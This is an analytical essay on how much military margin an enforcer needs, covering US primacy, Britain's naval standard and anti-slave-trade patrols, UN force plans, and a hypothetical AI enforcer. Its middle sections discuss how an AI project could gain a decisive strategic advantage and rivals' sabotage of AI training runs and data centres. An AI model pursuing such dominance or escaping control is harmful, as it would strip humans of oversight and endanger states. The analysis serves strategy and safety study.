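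For most of the 2000s, the United States accounted for more than two-fifths of the world's military spending. It spent far more than any rival, but less than all other countries combined. It was safe from a general coalition largely because many of the next-biggest spenders were its allies. If they had changed sides, the United States would have lost its margin over its opponents even with its own forces intact.

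Wohlforth's prediction that American dominance would be peaceful did worse than his prediction that it would last. Nuno Monteiro, who treats the two questions separately in *Unrest Assured*, counted the United States at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War. His explanation is that a weak state at odds with the only superpower has no other great power to protect it, so it has to give in or find its own means of defence, and nuclear weapons are the obvious choice. Dominance would then give weak states a stronger motive for the defection that the dominant state wants to prevent.

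India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and India's tests took American intelligence by surprise. North Korea tested its first in 2006. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea until it was exposed in 2004. The United States outspent each of these countries many times over, but it lacked timely information in some cases and an acceptable way to use force in others. In September 2001 it also lifted most of its sanctions on India and Pakistan to get their help against terrorism, which an enforcer with a single task would have had no reason to do.

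The largest war fought in the name of disarmament was the 2003 invasion of Iraq by the United States and its allies. They invaded over chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, but their own investigators later found no stockpiles. A weaker country with the same faulty intelligence couldn't have acted on it.

American primacy had successes too. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory by the end of 1996, and Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Bargains played a large part in all four cases, offering money, security assurances or an end to sanctions. Such bargains became less credible after rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew Libya's government in 2011 and Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. North Korean officials cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. They had concluded, as Schelling had, that compliance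 is worth little unless the powerful keep their promises to those who comply.

### A navy as strong as the next two

Britain made its required margin of naval strength an explicit rule in 1889, when the government adopted the two-power standard with the Naval Defence Act. The standard required the Royal Navy to have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, which were then France's and Russia's. The act provided £21.5 million for 70 ships, including ten battleships. British ministers had made similar comparisons since at least 1817.

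The rule measured Britain against a likely coalition, which makes it more useful than a ratio to the strongest rival alone. If the next two navies were equal, it required a lead of 2 to 1 over each. Competition continued despite the rule. France and Russia kept building and concluded an alliance in 1894, and Britain began another large programme the same year.

Diplomacy then reduced the number of navies likely to fight Britain. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, which left Germany as the one serious naval opponent. By 1912 the standard had therefore fallen from parity with two navies to a lead over one, and the government was openly aiming for 60% more modern battleships than Germany had.

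Britain's lead at sea did not prevent war in 1914, but it did keep the German battle fleet from winning control of the North Sea. At Jutland in 1916, Britain had 37 modern battleships and battlecruisers against Germany's 21. But German submarines, which neither standard counted, sank merchant ships fast enough in 1917 to threaten Britain's food supply. A margin rule for an enforcer could fail in the same way if it counted chips or missiles and a rival found a cheap weapon that made them irrelevant.

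### Sixty years against the slave trade

Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807, when its ships were carrying about half of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves. It then spent sixty years using its navy to try to stop everyone else's. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* calls this campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

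The squadron off West Africa averaged fewer than ten ships before 1835, about fifteen from 1835 to 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. At the peak, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), anti-slavery patrols took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy. Over the whole campaign, they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people.

Those numbers are small compared with the trade. Kaufmann and Pape report that slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade from 1811 to 1850, or 2.1 million in total, so the patrols freed at most about 7% as many. The patrols caught a larger share of the ships, because many of those they caught had not yet taken anyone aboard. Even if the navy had caught one slaving voyage in five, the trade would still have been profitable on average unless a capture cost the owner more than four times the profit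 from a successful voyage. In the late 1840s, when the squadron was at its largest, slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year, close to their all-time peak.

Britain had plenty of ships but no legal right to search foreign ones in peacetime, so it sought treaties with three main provisions: a mutual right of search, mixed courts with judges from both countries, and permission to condemn a ship fitted out for slaves even if it was carrying none. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the result as one of the first international treaty regimes, built on the idea of upholding a humanitarian norm by military means if necessary. But slavers could change flags. As long as one usable flag remained outside the system, often the American one, the treaties with everyone else achieved little.

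Britain dealt very differently with weak and strong countries, as Kaufmann and Pape's account makes plain.

| Country | What Britain did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Authorised searches without consent in 1839 | Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty in 1842 |
| Brazil | Authorised searches in 1845, then raided harbours and burned slave ships in 1850 | Brazil began to enforce its own ban in 1850 |
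| France | Searched ships under an 1831 agreement | French anger forced Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845 |
| United States | Claimed a right to check ships' flags in 1841 and acted in Cuban waters in 1858 | Britain backed down both times, and the United States agreed to searches only in 1862 |

The Royal Navy was much stronger than the American navy throughout, but Britain gave way in 1858 because it feared that the United States might seize Cuba, which British ships off the African coast could not prevent. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the quarrel with France also led to Britain's unwelcome alliance with Russia in 1845, which in turn contributed to the tsar's overconfidence before the Crimean War.

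By mid-century nearly 80% of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under the Brazilian or Portuguese flag. The decisive change came on land, when Brazil's government closed its ports to slavers after the raids of 1850. Imports fell from about 54,000 people in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. The closure did more to reduce the trade in a year than thirty warships had done in the previous five. Historians disagree about how far Brazil's leaders acted for their own reasons. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending roughly 80% of the Atlantic trade, which is consistent with the patrols' poor results if most of that effect came from pressure on governments.

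*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberal states should use force sparingly and look for other means, without expecting them to be easy. A more specific lesson for designing an enforcer is that access and choke points mattered much more than additional ships.

Britain spent far less on policing the slave trade ban than it lost by obeying the ban while competitors ignored it. Kaufmann and Pape put its total loss at 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. Ships, courts and diplomacy accounted for only 0.05 percentage points of that, which would be about $15 billion a year for the United States today. Most of the rest was lost business, such as the trade in slaves and falling exports to Africa and the West Indies. About 5,000 British people also died, mostly of disease.

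### From states to an AI enforcer

Many of Britain's and America's difficulties arose because they were countries with voters, soldiers and other priorities. Kaufmann and Pape think domestic politics explains the length of the slave-trade campaign better than anything else. Protestants outside the established church, who cared intensely about slavery, made up about 21% of the electorate after 1832, more than the usual gap of 4 to 16 percentage points between the two main parties. Their supporters in Parliament helped bring down a government in 1841 over a plan that would have let in slave-grown sugar. Yet in 1846 Parliament equalised the sugar duties, which raised demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba just as the navy was doubling its patrols. An AI with one fixed task wouldn't undermine its own work like that, but the governments that paid for it still could.

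War-weariness applies even less to an enforcing AI. The United States withdrew from Somalia after eighteen of its soldiers died, but an AI that lost eighteen drones would lose only money, which would make its threats more believable. Reluctance to lose soldiers also discourages governments from attacking on weak evidence, though the invasion of Iraq shows how easily that restraint can fail. The AI's designers would have to replace it, for instance by requiring several states to approve any attack.

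States also change leaders. The British campaign survived many changes of government, partly because the Foreign Office had a permanent Slave Trade Department from 1821 and committed officials stayed in their posts for decades. An AI enforcer would never have to retire, so its policy could be steadier than any government's, but a mistaken policy would also last longer because no election or death would end it. Replacing the system with a newer model would be similar to a change of leader, and we can't tell from the history of states how often the new model would keep the old one's goals.

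Other governments should react to an enforcing AI almost exactly as they have reacted to dominant states, because they would still be governments. They would hide their preparations, operate under any flag or in any jurisdiction the rules had left out, and retaliate where the enforcer was weak. They would also doubt its motives. French and American observers suspected that British patrols were a cover for control of the seas, even though Britain was losing money on the policy. An AI that inspected every advanced laboratory would learn many commercial and military secrets, and its operators would find it harder than the Royal Navy did to prove that they wanted them only to enforce the ban.

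## Gaining and keeping the margin

An AI enforcer could gain its margin in months, whereas Britain needed decades of shipbuilding to stay ahead of the next two navies. AI improves so fast that a developer slightly ahead in time can be far ahead in capability.

### How a lead in time becomes a ratio

If capability grows G-fold a year and a rival follows the same path L years behind, the leader's advantage over that rival is

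ratio = G^L

At tenfold growth a year, a six-month lead gives a ratio of about 3 to 1 and a one-year lead gives 10 to 1.

| Lead over the rival | Fourfold growth a year | Tenfold growth a year | 64-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 4 months | 1.6 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 6 months | 2 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 8 months | 2.5 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
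| 12 months | 4 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 64 to 1 |

Fourfold growth a year is roughly the recent pace of software progress alone. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, uses Eth and Davidson's estimate that better software has done as much for AI as doubling its compute every six months. Developers also buy more compute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025) reports that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If computation keeps getting cheaper at its historical rate, each dollar also buys 1.2 to 1.8 times as much every year. Multiplying the three rates gives about 10- to 14-fold growth a year. The 64-fold column fits a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and software doubles its effect every two months.

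At tenfold annual growth, the four-month lag of the best open-weight models in early 2026 corresponds to a ratio of about 2 to 1, and an eight-month Chinese lag to nearly 5 to 1. Neither is close to the 10 to 1 ratio that the enforcer in the ten-state example has over each state. Even a one-year lead would only make the leader equal to ten followers combined, if their capabilities add up.

These are ratios of inputs, and ten times the input may not give ten times the military power. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. Suppose military power is AI inputs raised to the power 0.3, multiplied by factories and weapons raised to the power 0.7. If the two sides have equal factories and weapons, a tenfold lead in AI only doubles military power. These exponents are invented. A lead can matter more than its ratio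 suggests if it decides whether an attack works at all, as it did in the Zero Energy tests.

Leads at the frontier may also be very short. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses, a potential weapon, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement doesn't establish how far apart the discoveries were or how far behind other developers are. But if the discoveries came within a month of each other, the ratio between the two companies was at most about 1.2 to 1, assuming tenfold growth a year.

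### Whether a modest lead can become decisive

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a modest lead might be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Paul Christiano had predicted a "soft takeoff", a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, in which many projects advance together. Kokotajlo accepted this prediction for the sake of argument and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain such an advantage. He thought a well-behaved project in that position might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

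Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should. The leader could have more ideas to work with than anyone else by using everything that others published and keeping its own discoveries secret, so it wouldn't have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined.

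Christiano replied that the leader would also need other people's secrets, which it could get only by trading. Projects that traded would advance much faster than one that kept everything to itself. He accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war this way, but doubted that a company could.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument after finding a different mistake in it. He had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 secret ideas that its rival would need three months to discover. If research becomes ten times faster for both, the rival needs only nine days. To keep a three-month lead, the leader must build up 300 secret ideas, which is difficult if most of its progress comes from public research that its rival can use too. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably have a large enough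 lead.

The formula for ratios shows the same effect. If growth rises from fourfold to 64-fold a year, a 2-to-1 ratio corresponds to a lead of two months instead of six. The ratio matters when two AI systems compete directly, but an enforcer also needs time to turn discoveries into sensors and interceptors. Faster progress could leave its ratio unchanged but give it too little time to build them before its rivals caught up.

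### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader could also pull away economically. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that two countries growing at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. That could change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, and its growth rate would rise as it got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

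Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. If one country starts with twice the output of another, it has three times as much by the time its own output has doubled. By the time its output has grown fiftyfold, it has 51 times as much.

Trade changes the result, since countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

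Forethought considers copying the best reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Followers can take apart the leader's robots or train their AI on the leader's, while the leader has to make each discovery itself. Most of the world's factories and workers would also be outside the leading country, so its companies would want to use their AI abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

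A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought secrecy would become easier once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets well enough to leak them. Even a small country might then succeed with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if other countries didn't attack it or cut off its trade. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis.

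If this account of growth is right, an agreement that only sets an enforcer's initial share of world power won't be enough. An enforcer with slightly more than half of the world's resources could reinvest them and pull further ahead. Unless the agreement also limited reinvestment, a margin that everyone considered safe at the start could soon grow past the safe maximum.

### When a lead compounds and when it shrinks

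Sytsma models the rivalry between a leading and a following economy. The model tracks the gap in the quality of their AI, the gap in how widely they use it, and the gap in hardware. If both have plenty of hardware, the first two gaps change as follows once the initial head start is over:

dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. Imitation closes the gaps at rates a and b. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. When a and b are positive, the lead compounds if βρ > ab and shrinks if βρ < ab. If a and b are both 0.2, imitation alone would halve each gap in about three and a half years, and ab is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, βρ is 0.01, so the lead shrinks. With both at 0.3, βρ is 0.09, so the lead grows.

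If better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh imitation, *a* becomes negative and the lead compounds by itself. A hardware shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware. That allows wider use, which improves its AI and raises its income again.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months and followed each for 20 years. The lead shrank in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader ended up at least 100 times as rich as the follower, and 96% of those simulations included AI that improved itself. Longer head starts made gaps this large more common. When investment could move quickly, they occurred in 46% of simulations with a three-month head start and 62% of those with a two-year one.

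These percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew the rate at which the quality gap grows or shrinks by itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulated leads were certain to compound from the start. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so led to a hundredfold gap. The upper limit of 0.50 rests on the assumptions that half of all software progress matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up from automated research. The model is more useful for showing what decides whether a lead lasts than for estimating how likely it is to last.

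Sytsma also tested a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich, then restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research. The table shows how often this prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

| Strength of the restrictions | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% |

Earlier action worked better against self-improving AI, and strong restrictions prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps. Sytsma warns that economic dominance doesn't by itself let a country coerce others, and the model leaves out alliances. Even so, a government that believed these results would have reason to act before it was sure the leader was pulling away.

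### Why a rival might attack early

War destroys things that both sides value, so they should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon explained why they may still fight. One reason is that a state whose power is growing can't bind itself to keep today's deal once it is stronger. Robert Powell, another political scientist, later developed the idea that large, rapid shifts in power cause wars in this way.

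Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, of which 10 is available now and 90 later. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and the war would cost it 20, so attacking is worth 30 to it. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole 10 now. Later it can expect only what its remaining strength can win, which is 4.5 if its chance of winning has fallen to 5%. Waiting is then worth at most 14.5, so it attacks, even though the war is wasteful. It would wait only if it expected its later chance of winning to stay above about 22%.

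The rising state would do better by promising half of the 90, but the promise is worthless if nothing forces the state to keep it. The builders of an enforcing AI face the same problem. They may sincerely intend to enforce only a pathogen ban, but their rivals see a machine that could soon make them helpless.

The prospect of nuclear retaliation makes preventive war much less attractive. If the declining state stood to lose 1,000 by attacking instead of 20, it would wait however weak it expected to become. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. They also expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it could see that its rival's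 AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union and China both went on to build large arsenals. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what would make such attacks more or less likely. They are among the writers who consider them least likely.

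A rival must also notice the threat. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that Chinese intelligence could probably follow technical progress inside American projects. But many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, so they might see the progress without feeling threatened by it. Both sides could also believe that they would win a war, because AI is harder to count than missiles.

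*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then they have good reason to stop any other state that is about to get it. Someone who doubts that rivals would fight must therefore doubt either that the advantage is decisive or that rivals would recognise it in time.

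### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using this motive to keep the peace. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that aims at dominance. It might start by secretly degrading a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that this arrangement already exists, though it needs maintenance. They recommend agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what each project is doing.

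A follower can erase a leader's lead by delaying its project, without destroying it. If the follower could delay the leader by two months in every six while its own work continued normally, an eight-month lead would disappear in two years. If each sabotaged the other, both would slow down.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Even then, a state might build a dangerous AI without meaning to provoke anyone. Better security could also undermine the arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became hard to sabotage secretly, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which is far more likely to lead to war. Protecting an enforcer's data centres against hackers could therefore make them more likely to be bombed.

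It is also unclear when a state should act. A new data centre may serve hospitals or train a military system, and a sudden improvement in software may need no new building. States will attack harmless projects if their threshold for acting is low, and may act too late if it is high. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly advise the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster, however AI develops.

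If MAIM worked as intended, it would also stop anyone from building a dominant enforcer without the other powers' agreement. From the outside, an AI meant to enforce a ban looks much like one meant to rule, since both need many chips, excellent intelligence and the means to defeat resistance.

### Racing to deploy first

Rivals may also respond to a threatening project by rushing their own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two states that can each deploy a very powerful AI before they know it is safe. Pre-emption here means deploying first, not attacking. The AI is safe with probability π, in which case its owner gains V and the other state gains nothing. If it isn't safe, both suffer a loss of D. Deploying costs I. The average results are

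first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

Both lines include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Being first is better whenever πV > I, however large D is. Suppose π is 80%, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The first to deploy loses 130 on average and the other state loses 200, so each prefers to be first even though both expect to lose. Doubling D to 2,000 raises the expected losses to 330 and 400, but each state still prefers to be first.

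The paper calls the conditions under which states deploy even though they expect a loss the "suicide region". With these figures, deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if V exceeds 262.5, but the race makes states deploy once V exceeds 12.5.

This reasoning assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy. If neither deployed, both would get zero, far better than losing 130. A state that could see its rival holding back would have good reason to hold back too. The paper acknowledges that cooperation was stable in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when the possible harm was larger than the advantage of being first. It argues that this result applies before a race starts, and that once a race is under way each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Whether a catastrophe deters anyone therefore depends on how bad it would be and on what the rivals can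 observe and believe about each other.

Concern about safety can make the race worse. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it will think deploying first cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With D at 1,000, that adds 100 to the value of being first. People who want to build an enforcer because they distrust everyone else's AI would be especially likely to reason this way, and their rivals may think the same about them.

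### The risk on the way to a large margin

An enforcer that is ten times as strong as each state may be quite secure once it exists. At a decisiveness of m = 2, it has about a 1% chance of losing to any one of them. But before it becomes that strong, rivals can see it growing and can still stop it.

Suppose the other states freeze their development while an enforcer starts level with the strongest of them and grows fourfold a year. The enforcer takes about 10 months to become three times as strong and about 20 months to become ten times as strong. If the chance of a preventive attack is 5% a month, the total risk is 39% by the time the enforcer reaches 3 to 1 and 64% by the time it reaches 10 to 1. With a 1% monthly chance, the figures are 9% and 18%. Nobody knows the monthly risk, but in either case reaching 10 to 1 is far more dangerous than fighting one state afterwards, and stopping at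 3 to 1 avoids about half the danger.

Growing faster shortens the period of danger but also gives rivals a stronger reason to attack. At 64-fold growth, the enforcer would need only a third of the time, under seven months, to reach 10 to 1. That lowers the total risk only if the monthly chance of attack rises less than threefold. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but a rival that discovered the project late would have little time to find out what it was for. Even a state that would gladly obey a pathogen ban might attack then, because it couldn't be sure that the finished enforcer would enforce only that ban.

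## Plans for an international enforcer

States would have less reason to attack a growing enforcer if they were building it together. Politicians, lawyers and strategists have drafted plans for a shared enforcer since 1919, and each plan depends on an assumption about how strong the enforcer would have to be.

### The League of Nations and the Saar

When diplomats were drafting the Covenant of the League of Nations, the former French prime minister Léon Bourgeois proposed an international army whose staff would also monitor members' armaments. According to *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020), the British and American delegations blocked the idea, partly because President Wilson thought Americans would never accept foreign inspection of their forces. In 1932 France proposed that all members set aside their major weapons for use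 only under a League mandate, but the great powers were unwilling to rewrite the Covenant.

The League assembled only one international force, a tiny one of about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers. In December 1934 they entered the Saar, a German territory under League administration, to keep order while its people voted on their future. Local Nazi leaders told their followers to shun the troops, but the boycott failed. The soldiers never had to use their weapons.

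The Saar had about 800,000 inhabitants, so the force had roughly 4 soldiers per 1,000 people, slightly more than the number of police per 1,000 people in the European Union today. That was enough to prevent street violence but far too few to stop Germany, since even the 100,000 soldiers that the Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany would have outnumbered the force 30 to 1. But the troops only needed to be stronger than local troublemakers, because Germany had agreed to the force and expected to win the vote, which it did with about 90%.

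### Punishment without a veto

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan to keep every country from having atomic bombs. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the controls and penalties were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. A state that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

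Baruch didn't say how large a force would carry out the punishment. An earlier American report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write and Baruch used as a starting point, had relied on warning time instead. It proposed that the authority spread its plants over many countries. A state that seized the plants on its own soil would need perhaps a year to build an arsenal, and its rivals could use the plants on their soil to arm in the same time. This design gave the authority itself no military margin.

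Baruch thought a warning without a penalty was too weak. Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen the earlier report, replied that a promise of punishment added nothing to the treaty. Punishing a great power meant going to war with it, and a voting rule couldn't make other states more willing to fight or more likely to win. In Becker's formula, abolishing the veto removes one reason the chance of punishment might be low, but that chance still depends on someone being able and willing to punish.

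The Soviet Union was the obvious target, and under Baruch's plan the American atomic monopoly would last until the controls were in place. Soviet delegates proposed instead that states destroy all bombs within three months, discuss controls later and keep the veto. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council.

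### What the great powers would lend

Article 43 of the UN Charter says that members will make armed forces available to the Security Council under special agreements. In 1947 the Military Staff Committee, on which the five permanent members' military chiefs are represented, tried to settle how large these forces should be. Four of the five submitted these estimates for the whole force:

| Power | Ground divisions | Aircraft |
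|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 3,800 |
| France | 16 | 1,275 |
| Soviet Union | 12 | 1,200 |
| Britain | 8 to 12 | 1,200 |

Lopez-Claros and colleagues quote the former UN official Brian Urquhart, who said the United States alone would supply over 300,000 troops, 1,250 bombers and 2,250 fighters. The committee, however, had asked for estimates of the total.

Even the highest estimate was small compared with a great power's army. Western intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions in the late 1940s, nearly nine times the American estimate for the force, although many were short of men. The planners could accept a small force because the veto ruled out action against any of the five permanent members. They also agreed that the moral weight and potential power behind a Security Council decision would reduce the force required. As long as the five were united, a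 dozen divisions could be enough against a smaller aggressor, because the five had far larger armies in reserve.

The powers disagreed most about who would supply the force and where it would be stationed. The Soviet Union insisted that all five make contributions equal in size and type. Under that rule, the force could have at most five times as many bombers or warships as the weakest power could spare, which would have been few, because China was in the middle of a civil war. The other powers wanted each state to contribute what it had most of, which would have made the air and sea forces mainly American. The Soviet Union also wanted the contingents to stay in their own countries until needed and to go home within three months of finishing a task. Its rivals wanted to use bases abroad. Both Soviet demands would have kept the UN force from becoming an American one in practice, but they would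 also have made it smaller and slower.

The states never concluded the agreements. In 1948 UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie asked for a guard of up to 5,000 people to supervise truces and votes. Even the United States, Britain and France had reservations about its size, and Lie had to reduce the proposal to 800. Later, 19 governments promised to keep troops on standby for UN missions, but in May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, none of them agreed to send any. An enforcer that depends on borrowed troops may therefore have none when it needs them, even if its members have pledged to provide them.

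### An army for a disarmed world

The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn tried to solve both problems, the great powers' strength and their unreliability. Their book *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) proposed that all states disarm completely while the UN built up its own army. This army would have 200,000 to 600,000 full-time volunteers and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. States could keep lightly armed police, but no more than two per 1,000 inhabitants and never more than 500,000.

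Under Clark and Sohn's plan, the Soviet Union, with roughly 210 million people, could have kept about 420,000 police. A standing UN force of 600,000 would have outnumbered them by 1.4 to 1, and by more than 4 to 1 with all its reserves. The UN's actual advantage would have been larger, because only the UN would have had tanks, warships and combat aircraft. A separate UN agency would also have held some nuclear weapons, which it could release to the force only if a state had used nuclear weapons or was about to.

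An army like that could take over the world, so Clark and Sohn added safeguards. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965) summarises those in their 1960 edition. No nation could supply more than 3% of the force, and the twelve most populous countries could not provide its top commanders or host its bases. The main bases would be on islands or peninsulas that were easy to defend, and Sohn later suggested places such as Iceland, Malta and Trinidad. Sohn also wanted a committee of five or seven people instead of a single general to command the force, with members preferably from small nations.

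Under the 3% limit, at least 34 nations would have to take part, so a mutiny by one nation's soldiers would involve only a small part of the force. But while a committee may be less likely than a general to seize power, it may also be slower to stop someone else from seizing it. According to the 1965 article, Clark and Sohn offered no evidence that their scheme was workable, and it would have made militarily important countries unimportant and unimportant ones important by decree.

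Lopez-Claros and colleagues updated the scheme in 2020. They doubled the upper limits to 1.2 million full-time soldiers and 2.4 million reservists, raised each nation's limit to 5%, and banned the force from having weapons of mass destruction. They also proposed dividing the world into 11 to 20 regions, each holding 5% to 10% of the troops, arms and arms factories. A state that captured everything in one region would still face at least 90% of the force, a ratio of at least 9 to 1 if the captured equipment were as good as the rest. They estimated that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 per person on Earth.

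These numbers make sense only after disarmament. China alone has about two million soldiers today, so a UN army of 1.2 million would start out weaker than several of the countries it was supposed to police. Clark and Sohn planned to give the UN its margin of strength by reducing everyone else's forces, which takes far fewer UN soldiers than building a larger army but requires every large state to agree.

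The American government adopted much the same goal. Its plan of September 1961, *Freedom from War*, would have cut national forces in three stages while a UN Peace Force grew, until no state had the military power to challenge that force. The more detailed version of 1962 left states with only the forces they needed for internal order and the troops they owed to the UN. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* points out that the force would also have to control its own supplies, because a state could cripple it without fighting, by withholding factories or transport.

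Neither version gave a ratio, and the promised margin was over any single state, not a coalition. The Soviet Union accepted the goal of general disarmament but opposed a powerful UN army because it expected the West to control it. It wanted Western, communist and neutral countries to share the command equally, which the Americans thought would paralyse the force. The Soviet Union feared a force too strong to stop and the United States feared one too weak to act, so each saw the danger in one of the two limits on a margin.

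### How the force would deal with a large state

The journal *International Organization* published a symposium on these plans in 1963. In his contribution, *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force*, Schelling (1963) warned against expecting to find an ideal strategy for such a force, since it was hard enough to find one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. Even talking about strategy would be awkward, because the force would have to plan for war against its own members. NATO already avoided planning for some politically sensitive contingencies. Schelling imagined that a distrustful political authority might appoint several generals to command on alternate days, as Rome did when Hannibal invaded.

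Schelling had laid out the main choices a year earlier in an article on the role of deterrence in total disarmament. If one country attacked another, the force could try to hold the attacker back, invade it, destroy its weapons from a distance or threaten it with punishment. If a country was rearming at home, holding it back wouldn't help unless a blockade could cut off something it needed. Without such a blockade, the force would have to invade, bombard or threaten the country.

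Clark and Sohn's force could occupy a large country that had given up, but probably not one that kept fighting. The United States, for example, had about 180 million people in 1960. Occupying it at the density of the American occupation of Germany, 2.2 soldiers per 1,000 people, would take about 400,000 soldiers, which the standing force could supply. At the 20 per 1,000 that Britain used in Malaya, it would take 3.6 million, twice the force's full strength with reserves.

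A large country could also outgrow the force quickly. The American armed forces grew from about 460,000 members in 1940 to 1.8 million in 1941. An enforcer with 600,000 soldiers would have been larger in 1940 but only a third as large a year later. To stop a country with that much industry, an enforcer has to act in the first months of the buildup or already control its factories.

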